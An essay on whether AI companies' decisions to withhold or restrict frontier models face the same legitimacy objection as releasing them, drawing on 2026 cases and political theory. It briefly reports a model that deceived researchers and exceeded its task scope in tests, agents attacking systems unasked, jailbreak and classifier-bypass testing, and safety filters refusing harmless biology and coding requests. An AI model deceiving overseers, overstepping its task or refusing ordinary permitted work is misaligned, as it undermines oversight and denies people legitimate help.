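# Whether private decisions to withhold or restrict AI face the same legitimacy objection as decisions to release it

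## The objection to private risk-setting and the models developers have held back

A few private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence models, known as frontier models. Each company largely decides for itself when a model is ready, who may use it, what it costs and which requests it will refuse. The United States now has a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

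Critics of private risk-setting say that a company releasing a powerful model decides how much danger other people will live with. Their legitimacy objection is that a private developer lacks the authority to set risks or burdens for people who neither consented nor can hold it to account. They usually raise it about releases. But developers also withhold AI, and in 2026 they delayed models, cancelled them, limited them to chosen partners and set them up to decline whole subjects, mostly citing safety. Each of these decisions leaves some people without something they could have used, and those people rarely have a say either.

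### The objection in steps, and its mirror

Written out, the objection to a release runs like this:

1. The release of a powerful model exposes third parties, people who are neither its maker nor its customers, to some risk.
2. Those people did not consent to the risk.
3. They cannot remove the developer from its position or overturn its decision.
4. Nobody may set risks for other people without their consent, or at least some means by which they can hold the decider to account.
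5. The developer therefore lacks the authority to decide on the release.

The objection rests mainly on a general principle about consent and accountability, which people who make the argument often leave unstated. Without that principle, the rest of the argument also describes a good deal of ordinary commerce. A haulage firm, for example, sends forty-ton trucks past schools whose pupils never agreed to it. The usual answer is that legislators set the speed limits, inspectors check the brakes and courts make the firm pay for accidents, so the pupils' parents have some indirect influence over the risk. A frontier developer is also subject to laws and courts, but it mostly decides the largest question, how much danger is acceptable, for itself.

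Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that the model could, on its own, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. If Anthropic had put the model on general sale, a criminal might have used it to attack a hospital that had never bought anything from the company. The hospital's patients would have borne a risk that Anthropic chose for them.

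Now suppose that Anthropic withholds the model. The hospital's own technicians, who might have used it to find the flaw first, cannot use it either. If the criminal gets in some other way, the patients whose operations the hospital cancels are harmed by a decision that, again, they had no part in. They did not consent to it and cannot vote Anthropic out. The mirror argument replaces the opening premise, about the risk of a release, with one about the harm of withholding, and keeps the other steps.

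Whether the mirror argument works depends on how one reads the principle. If "risks" includes forgone benefits (goods that people would have had if the developer had released the model, or released it sooner), the mirror argument is as sound as the original. But many people see a difference between harming someone and failing to help, and a defender of withholding will want the principle to cover only harming. An opponent will reply that the hospital is hacked just as badly either way. The hospital example can't settle this disagreement, because both sides agree about what happened to the hospital.

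Both arguments also depend on what alternatives are available. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, and it is small where criminals already have a tool about as good. Likewise, withholding a model does less harm if the hospital has another model or route that gives it roughly the capability it cannot get from Anthropic.

### Being entitled and being right

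Political theorists use the word "legitimacy" in two senses. In one, a decider is legitimate if it is entitled to make the decision. In the other, which owes most to the sociologist Max Weber, a decider is legitimate if people accept it as the proper one. A company can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. For example, it may be popular but have no right to the power it holds. Opinion polls and forum threads are evidence of acceptance, but the legitimacy objection concerns entitlement, and "legitimate" below always has that meaning.

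A decision is justified, on the other hand, if it was the right one to make. Suppose a town's elected council, which has the authority to close an old bridge, misreads the engineer's report and votes to keep it open. That night, a resident who has read the report correctly drags barriers across the road. He is right that the bridge should be closed, but he has no authority to close it. Most of his neighbors would thank him for closing it that night, and most would also want the council to take over in the morning.

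Whether it was wise to restrict a model and whether the company was entitled to make that decision are separate questions that are easy to confuse. In Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the program through which chosen organizations use Mythos Preview, the company reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity security flaws. That is decent evidence that giving the model to defenders was a good idea, but no evidence that Anthropic was entitled to choose the defenders. Likewise, the fact that nobody elected Anthropic does not show that a general release would have been wiser.

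A company's ownership of its model does not by itself settle whether withholding the model is legitimate. The law usually allows an owner to decline to sell, but the same ownership also allows the company to release the model, and critics of releases have never thought that ownership was enough to justify them. Anyone who thinks ownership is enough to justify withholding but not release needs a further reason for treating the two differently.

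### Five ways to withhold a model, and who pays

The most thorough way to hold back a model is not to build it, so that nobody has it, including the developer. Everyone who would have used the model loses the discoveries and products it would have led to. Because nobody learns what the model could have done, nobody can measure that loss or identify the people who suffered it. The developer also loses revenue and research. OpenAI came close to this in September 2026, when it paused training of its most advanced models (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

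When a developer builds a model but does not release it, the losses fall more unevenly. Would-be customers cannot use the model at all. The company loses sales after spending money to develop it, but can still use it internally. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the public learned that it would not get access.

Selected access means giving a model to chosen partners but not to the public. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, for example, offers advanced models early to defenders the company considers high-priority, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. Organizations outside such a program miss this benefit and also lose ground to those inside it, as when one bank can repair its software while a rival has to wait. Attackers may also shift to organizations that haven't yet had the chance to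 patch. Outsiders do get some of the benefit, because a partner that fixes widely used software protects everyone who installs the fix.

When a developer releases a model that refuses certain classes of request, the burden falls mainly on particular professions. Most customers notice little, but a virologist or a security tester may find the model nearly useless for their work. They get worse answers and waste time, and often money as well, since developers charge by the amount of text a model processes.

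A strict safety threshold works less directly than the other restrictions. Developers publish levels of capability or risk at which they promise to add safeguards or hold a model back, and a stricter level triggers one of the other restrictions sooner and more often. The burden falls on future users, mostly through delays.

### Why a strict threshold is a choice about costs

Setting a risk threshold is partly a value judgment, because it depends on how the developer weighs a possible disaster against the benefits of release. Suppose a release would bring benefits worth B and carries a probability p of a disaster causing harm H. A developer that cares only about expected totals should hold the model back when p × H is greater than B, or when p is greater than B/H. That threshold is 0.1 percent if the developer judges the disaster to be a thousand times as bad as the benefit is good, and 1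 percent if it judges the disaster to be a hundred times as bad.

No company calculates its threshold this neatly, and nobody knows p, H or B for a frontier model. Still, every threshold implies some ratio of this sort. The people counted in H, such as the patients of the hacked hospital, are largely different from those counted in B, such as the researchers who wanted the model for their work. A developer that chooses a threshold is therefore deciding how much one group's losses count against another's. A lax threshold puts more of the losses on possible victims, a strict one puts more on would-be users, and no threshold spares both groups.

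Tests are imprecise, so somebody has to decide what an unclear result means. In August 2026 OpenAI ran internal evaluations on a coming model, GPT-6 Astra, and concluded that it "cannot rule out" cyber capabilities at the level it designates critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company responded with more safety testing and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. Under a rule like that, doubt alone is enough to trigger a delay, so users may have to wait because the tests are imprecise as well as because a model is dangerous. In this case the doubt proved justified by OpenAI's own measure. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that when the phased release began on September 3, just under four weeks later, OpenAI said the model was its first to cross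 the critical threshold and initially limited it to businesses so that they could deal with vulnerabilities.

When a company publishes a threshold, even outsiders who dislike the level know in advance what the company will do and can complain if it does otherwise. They can't do this with decisions made outside the published rules. Anthropic publicly sets out how its safeguards will rise with capability in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it noted in a footnote that its decision to keep Mythos Preview from general release did not stem from that policy's requirements. The company may well have judged correctly, but it was using its discretion, and nobody could have predicted the decision from its published rules.

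### From GPT-2 to Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI set an early precedent for withholding a model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). It declined to publish the full version because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a much smaller version immediately and larger ones in May and August. On November 5 it released the full model with open weights, which meant that anyone could download, run and modify it, and that OpenAI could not recall it. The company said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

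That outcome fits two explanations about equally well. The staged release may have given people time to prepare, or there may have been little to fear. In August 2019, two young researchers from Brown University had trained and published a model of the same size using much the same method, so the last part of the delay kept little from anyone. GPT-2 is very limited by current standards, and it is of interest now mainly because it made withholding a model a recognized option.

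Claude Mythos Preview was a much more serious case. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, and said at the same time that it would not release the model to the public. Its main stated reason was cybersecurity, because the skills that make the model valuable to defenders could also speed up attackers if everyone had them. The company was less worried about other dangers, and judged that catastrophic risk from novel chemical or biological weapons would stay low, "with substantial uncertainty", even under a general release.

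Anthropic gave access to a set of partners rather than the public, under the name Project Glasswing, and only for cybersecurity work. The *Project Glasswing* page lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The listed price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, where tokens are the fragments of text by which developers bill.

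On June 2 Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. It said a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible criterion, and Anthropic both devised and applied it. The extension brought the program to roughly 200 members, but in the same post Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber tools. By that estimate, the program was reaching at most one in a thousand of those likely to need them.

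On June 9, nine weeks after the restricted launch, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with heavy safeguards, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. The partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. So the public received most of the general ability, while the strongest hacking skills stayed with selected users. A US government order then interrupted access from June 12 until July 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarks on how quickly Anthropic had moved from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. The change looks even faster in the company's own posts. It wrote on June 2 that it had not yet developed safeguards that were robust enough, and on June 9 that it had.

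Outsiders tested those safeguards before launch, but Anthropic decided whether the results were good enough for a general release. Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behavior) in over 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief initial window.

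Fable 5 also provides the clearest record of safeguards blocking harmless requests. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor traffic, detect attempts to copy the model and requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and pass them to a weaker model, at launch Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's support pages, the safeguards also block a narrow set of AI-development tasks and check files, search results and other material that the user did not type. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged using a "safety margin", meaning that it blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Another classifier, trained in response to a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported, flagged still more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging.

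Users complained within hours. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a 'Permanent Underclass'* describes users who could not get answers to biology questions simple enough for a third-grader's homework. Blocked prompts still used tokens, which cost twice as much as Opus 4.8's. One Reddit user called the model "completely unusable right now".

Anthropic said the safeguards took effect in under 5 percent of sessions on average. Both accounts can be accurate, because that average covers all users. A programmer might go weeks without being blocked, but biologists ran into the safeguards almost always, because Anthropic had set the model to divert most requests in biology and chemistry.

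Anthropic explained the trade-off in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7. Starting with a very broad filter let the company release Fable 5 while it refined the filter, instead of withholding the model from everyone for weeks or months. By that date it had cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests, mostly on everyday health and educational questions. Professional biology and drug development remained off limits in the general product, though Anthropic has introduced a verification program that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards. If Anthropic's estimate of the delay is right, biologists had their access restricted so that programmers would not have to wait. That choice can be defended, but the biologists were not asked about it.

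In April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, and offered it only to select "trusted" users. The Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) reports the companies' reason, that biological research can be used for harm as well as good, and then raises the question of who defines a legitimate user, particularly for researchers outside Western institutions. A list of trusted users may treat a biologist in Lahore differently from one in Boston, whereas a filter on requests treats them alike. Anyone left off the list also gets no model at all, while a Fable 5 user who is blocked still gets a weaker one.

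The concern with GPT-6.1 Astra was the model's own behavior. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it was holding the model back because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, put it. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, adds that in internal tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond the scope of its tasks. Vetting customers would not have fixed this, which may be why OpenAI did not release the model to a selected group instead.

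The Associated Press called OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 a delay, while Gangwar reported that the company had canceled a launch planned for October. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in the same month, and GPT-6.1 was meant to handle longer work with less human help. The immediate effect on users was that they missed out on an improvement. That loss is real but modest, and much smaller than missing out on the first model of its kind.

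Two days later Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and, to keep it from hackers, gave it only to a small group of vetted cybersecurity partners. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach", as Hürriyet Daily News reported. Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reported no timeline for a public release. On October 13, 13 days after the first announcement, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. The page title said the model was for everyone, but Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders*, reported that in its consumer products Google was rolling the model out to subscribers on its AI Pro and Ultra plans.

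If safety testing filled the thirteen days, it caused a very short delay compared with the nine months for GPT-2, but it is hard for outsiders to be sure that it did. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, recalled that Google's chief executive had promised a major model for June that never came out. Mills also cited a Bloomberg report, which Google called inaccurate, that some employees found Argon lacking in internal tests. Similarly, Gizmodo thought a shortage of computing capacity probably mattered at least as much as safety in how Anthropic rationed its Mythos-class models. A company can have both safety and commercial reasons for a delay, and a commercial motive would not make the delay unjustified. But it does make the delay harder for outsiders to judge, since only the company knows how much each reason counted.

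## The view that withholding is the same unaccountable power

Some critics of AI companies think that a company with no right to release a frontier model has no right to withhold it either, because both are answers to the same question of whether the public gets the model. A court without jurisdiction is in roughly the same position, since it may neither convict a defendant nor acquit him. These critics therefore accept the mirror argument, and hold that a hospital that goes without Mythos Preview has the same complaint as a hospital that a release would expose to attack.

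This view does not imply that developers should release more. A company with a finished model has to decide what to do with it, and leaving it on a server is also a decision, so it makes little sense to demand that the company stop deciding. The objection is that the company makes the decision and nobody else can change it. Someone can hold this view and still approve of what the company decided. Ben Van Roo wrote in his newsletter essay *The Mythos Paradox* that Anthropic chose the most responsible option it had when it set up Project Glasswing, but that it was still a structural problem that Anthropic got to make the choice.

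### Karpf on who should set the pace

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay proposing that the industry slow the development of frontier models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agreed that the commercial race is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and granted that Amodei believes what he writes. But he did not think Amodei or anyone else in the industry should set the pace.

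Karpf argued first from incentives. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf thought all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any that got in its way. A company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again whenever it chooses, and people who were counting on its caution cannot hold it to its word.

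Karpf's best example is Amodei's offer to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, much like that of employees. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argued that evaluators invited by Anthropic have no such backing, and that if they earn a fifth of what the engineers around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He also quoted the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR, the evaluation group Amodei had named as an example, has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

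Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that in June Amodei had called for mandatory testing and for a government power to block or reverse deployments. Karpf's argument is also incomplete, because most of his reasons are grounds for expecting self-regulation to fail, and a company could in principle answer them by building a good record. Anyone who thinks that even a company with a perfect record would lack authority needs a claim about power itself.

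### Power in kind hands

The philosopher Philip Pettit made such a claim in *Republicanism* (1997), where he argues that freedom requires more than the absence of interference. He gives the example of a slave whose kind master never beats him, rarely gives him orders and lets him spend the day as he likes. Nobody is interfering with this slave, but it would be odd to call him free, because his master could change his mind tomorrow and nothing would stop him. The slave knows this, and takes care to keep his master in a good mood.

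Pettit calls his alternative "freedom as non-domination." One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere at its own discretion in choices the other is able to make, even if it never does. Its power is discretionary if nothing forces it to take account of the other's interests and opinions. A judge who imprisons a thief under a law that voters can change interferes with him, but she doesn't dominate him if the checks on her power are effective.

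Anthropic decided who could join Glasswing, so a software maintainer who hopes for a place has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Fair-minded staff improve his chances, but he still depends on their goodwill. This dependence is the strongest ground for applying the legitimacy objection to withholding, because nobody has to show that the company has chosen badly or will do so in the future.

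It is less clear that refusing someone a model counts as interference. Pettit thought that some omissions do count, such as a pharmacist's refusal, for no good reason, to sell a medicine that someone urgently needs. An earlier example from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick supports the opposite view. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he described a medical researcher who makes a new drug from materials that others can easily get, and who sells it only on his own terms. Nozick concluded that the researcher makes nobody worse off, because he has taken nothing they needed to make the drug themselves.

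In both examples a sick person may go without medicine. The main difference is that people already rely on pharmacies, while nobody had relied on a drug that didn't exist yet. Anthropic looked more like the researcher when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. A developer would look more like the pharmacist if it withdrew a model on which hospitals already ran their records, or if its model had become the only adequate defense against attackers. Substitutes matter too, because a patient with a second pharmacy across the street isn't really at the mercy of the first. Pettit's theory therefore supports the critics in proportion to how far people depend on one company, and gives them little support against a minor developer that declines to sell a minor model.

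### Choosing Glasswing's partners

Selected access adds another difficulty, because the company must also choose who gets the model. Suppose Anthropic had picked Glasswing's partners by a respectable public principle, such as strengthening democracies. It would have had to decide which states were democratic enough to get the model early, and to deal with governments that disputed its decisions. An ally might have begun jailing its opposition between the first and second rounds of access. Once some small democracies had the model, a large autocracy could have demanded it too, and made threats to get it.

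A more modest principle, such as giving the model to defenders first, raises the same questions less openly. An American company will tend to think first of the firms whose systems Americans use, while an Indonesian citizen may think her government's cybersecurity agency has a better claim. Neither is making a technical mistake. Critics of Anthropic's role conclude that these choices are too political for any private company to make, even a careful and well-meaning one.

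They are right that the choice is political. But their argument also counts against some of the bodies that might make it instead of Anthropic. The United States government would favor Americans too, and the Indonesian citizen can't vote in its elections. No option is neutral, since giving the model to everyone or to no one would also leave some countries better off than others. The argument supports giving the decision to a body that answers to more of the people affected, but it doesn't show that such a body exists.

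### Being affected and having a say

Many complaints about Glasswing rest on the all-affected principle in political theory, which holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, or, in a maxim of Roman law, "what touches all must be approved by all". Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* similarly objects that the program left out the field that studies AI's social and democratic consequences, and that it will never brief the industries whose workers' livelihoods are at risk.

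The principle treats release and withholding alike. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that it must cover everyone whom a decision might affect, under any option that might be on the table, because nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until it has been made. For a frontier model, this includes both the patients whom a release might endanger and the researchers whom a delay might hold up. Under the principle, they all have the same claim to a say before the company decides, and the company can't remove that claim by choosing the cautious option. Goodin recognized a problem with this reading, which is that it gives nearly everyone a say in almost every decision.

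Nozick thought the principle was false. If four men propose to a woman, her answer will greatly affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. When an orchestra depends on a great conductor for its income, his retirement may cost the musicians their jobs, but they have no right to vote on whether he retires. In each case one person has a right to make the decision, and the effect on others doesn't take that right away. Nozick suspected that the principle might cover nothing once people set aside the decisions that others have a right to make and the acts that violate somebody's rights.

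His examples show that being affected by a decision isn't enough to deserve a say in it. But they are persuasive in large part because the woman and the conductor are deciding how to live their own lives, and forcing either of them would be close to servitude. A company deciding which banks get to repair their software first has no comparable personal stake. It can appeal to its property rights, but the critics dispute whether those rights extend to such a decision. The critics can more easily defend a much narrower principle than the claim that everyone affected deserves a say. On this principle, which is close to Pettit's view, people should have some control over a decision when it affects something they badly need, when they can't get that thing elsewhere, and when the decider would give up little of its own freedom by sharing control.

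Nozick's reply would favor withholding over release if a reckless release violated people's rights, since a refusal merely fails to help them. But the attacker is usually a criminal, not the developer, so a strict follower of Nozick might conclude that both decisions are the company's own business. That would again treat them alike, but by dropping the objection to release.

### A refusal to an elected government

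A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tests the view differently, because the customer asking for fewer restrictions was an elected government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work were looser than its commercial terms but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can select and kill people without a human decision. In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

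Amodei's stated reasons were partly technical and partly political. He wrote to the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If he refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

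Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That morning, his under secretary, Emil Michael, had emailed Amodei about their latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

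Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had relied on two statutes. It won the first case on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it due process and misapplied a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She added that the department was free to choose another vendor. Anthropic lost the second case on September 25, when the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the company's exclusion under a broader law from 2018.

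The two courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the appeals court found that they acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. The second law also reaches further, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The appeals court's majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In November, Morse thought the court would likely agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

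Hegseth publicly made a version of the legitimacy objection. He accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The appeals court took a similar view, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On this argument, voters can remove the president and Congress can change the law on surveillance, but a supplier that voters can't remove overrides both when it forbids what the law allows.

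The majority also had no reason to doubt that Anthropic shaped Claude with "noble intentions", but held that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges were interpreting a procurement law and didn't rely on political philosophy, but their reasoning resembles Pettit's view that good intentions don't make dependence harmless.

Anthropic's side has a good answer to the charge of a veto. A veto would have stopped the Pentagon from acting, but Anthropic's refusal left it free to use another company's model for everything it could do before. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal at about the time Anthropic lost its place. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude, and he publicly accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military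 decisions.

The two restrictions were also known in advance and contained no technical lock. Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once deployed. A fixed rule gives the supplier much less power than case-by-case permission would. Michael said, however, that Anthropic's leaders had proposed at a December meeting that officials call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. If that is accurate, it is the most troubling part of the government's case, because an official waiting on the phone for approval would depend on the company's decision. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

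The department depended on Claude to some extent, since it allowed up to 180 days to remove it. That dependence is a reason to plan for a second supplier, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to do whatever the law permits. Neither court ordered Anthropic to supply Claude for the two uses. The objection would be much stronger if Anthropic had been the only company able to do the work.

Elections don't entirely settle the matter in the government's favor either. Pettit demands that states, too, be controlled by the people subject to their power, and Americans under mass surveillance would have a complaint of their own. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, concluded that the government can't use this law to blacklist a company for enforcing its usage limits openly and honestly, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic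 as supply chain risk* (2026). If she is right, both parties to the dispute had too much discretion, and the government had more than the company.

### When the government did the withholding

In June 2026 the US government took over some of the decisions that critics had said a company shouldn't make. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department began requiring a license for any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, to use Fable 5 or the related but less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't quickly identify which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone.

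On June 26 the department allowed some trusted organizations to use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 customers that the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI was responding to a request rather than an order, though after what had happened to Anthropic, it may have felt it had little choice. Commerce lifted its controls on June 30.

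If the objection is only that the decider is private, it should have disappeared in June, and for Connor Leahy, US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, it largely did. He told Axios that "regulation should never come from industry", compared companies to players who shouldn't referee their own match, and argued that government should have the authority despite its present limitations.

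Most of the other critics kept objecting. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got access: "No law. No process. No oversight." The Stimson Center, in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), objected to both Anthropic's restrictions and the government's, arguing that they concentrate control over AI in a few hands. It allowed that Anthropic's temporary limits on Mythos may have been right but did not accept the company as a permanent gatekeeper.

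In *Leviathan Waking*, the policy writer Dean Ball compared the order with a Food and Drug Administration decision. When that agency rejects a drug, it must give legally recognized reasons, and the company can appeal. The officials who cut off Fable 5 had no such procedure to follow. Ball wanted Congress to pass a law constraining both industry and government. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, also told Axios that neither should have full control.

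Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepts that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but asks for a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It says the letter Anthropic received gave no specifics about the security concern. A biologist whom Fable 5 had turned away that week might have made parts of the same complaint about Anthropic, although the company had published its reasons for the filter.

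Other objections in June were about whether the order was justified. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research behind the order and found no risk that other public models didn't already pose. His objection is about marginal risk, and would apply equally to an order from a faultless regulator.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, moved in the opposite direction from most critics. In the spring he compared Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview unfavorably with OpenAI's broad release of GPT-5.5, which he suggested would finally let defenders use a cyber model. When the government later took Fable 5 away from everyone, including defenders, he blamed Amodei for alarming Washington. His earlier complaint seems to have been more about Anthropic and its caution than about who holds the power to withhold.

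These reactions suggest that most of the critics who objected on grounds of legitimacy cared less about whether the decision-maker was public or private than about whether it had to follow rules and answer to someone. The evidence is thin, because few of them had commented on both the company's restrictions and the government's. But people who lost access under the June order could at least argue in court that the department had exceeded its legal powers. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order partly on that ground, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Probably no one could have brought the same case over Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview, because no statute had given the company that power and so there were no statutory limits for it to exceed.

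## The accelerationist view that withholding is the worse decision

People who object to private power on principle can dislike a company's decision whether it releases a model or withholds it. Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as quickly as possible, care a great deal which it chooses, because they think withholding a finished model usually does more harm than releasing it. They don't see withholding as a neutral default, since people are dying of diseases and living in poverty that better models could help to end.

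### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the best-known version of this claim, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, on October 16, 2023. He wrote that AI could save lives "if we let it" and that medicine was in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). He concluded that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

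Andreessen also raised a legitimacy objection in the manifesto, complaining of experts who were "unelected, and unaccountable" and who played God with other people's lives. He was attacking people who would hold the technology back, but critics of AI companies say much the same about executives who release dangerous models.

In early reviews, 404 Media accused him of fighting a strawman, and Fortune (2023) doubted that anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. That objection is much weaker now, because by the summer of 2026 Anthropic was diverting most biology requests to a weaker model, and by September the heads of several leading developers were asking for slower progress at the frontier. Fortune also asked about the lives that AI could just as theoretically end, and that question has held up better.

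### The replies to Amodei in autumn 2026

Karpf attacked Amodei's call for a slowdown for coming from the industry. Amodei is also an awkward opponent for accelerationists because he accepts so much of their case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that not building it deprives humanity of benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wanted to slow down, partly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

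President Trump rejected the proposed AI slowdown within two days, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc (2026), *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On September 15, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a conference audience to "run as fast as you can" and said that no new laws were needed (Stanciuc (2026), *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). A few days later, he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero.

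*Hey Dario* (2026), a Washington Free Beacon editorial, approvingly quoted Sacks's social media reply to Amodei. Sacks wrote that if Amodei wanted to slow down, he should do so and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks objected to suspending antitrust law so that developers could form a cartel, and to a regulatory approval process that would override product liability. He also doubted that the motive was purely altruistic. Thompson expressed a milder form of this doubt in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026). *Hey Dario* added that cooperating with China on pacing would give up America's lead.

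Sacks bases his case on markets, liability and doubts about Amodei's motives, and the editorial adds rivalry with China. Little of this resembles the manifesto, since neither the editorial nor the part of Sacks's post that it quotes mentions a patient who might die waiting for a cure.

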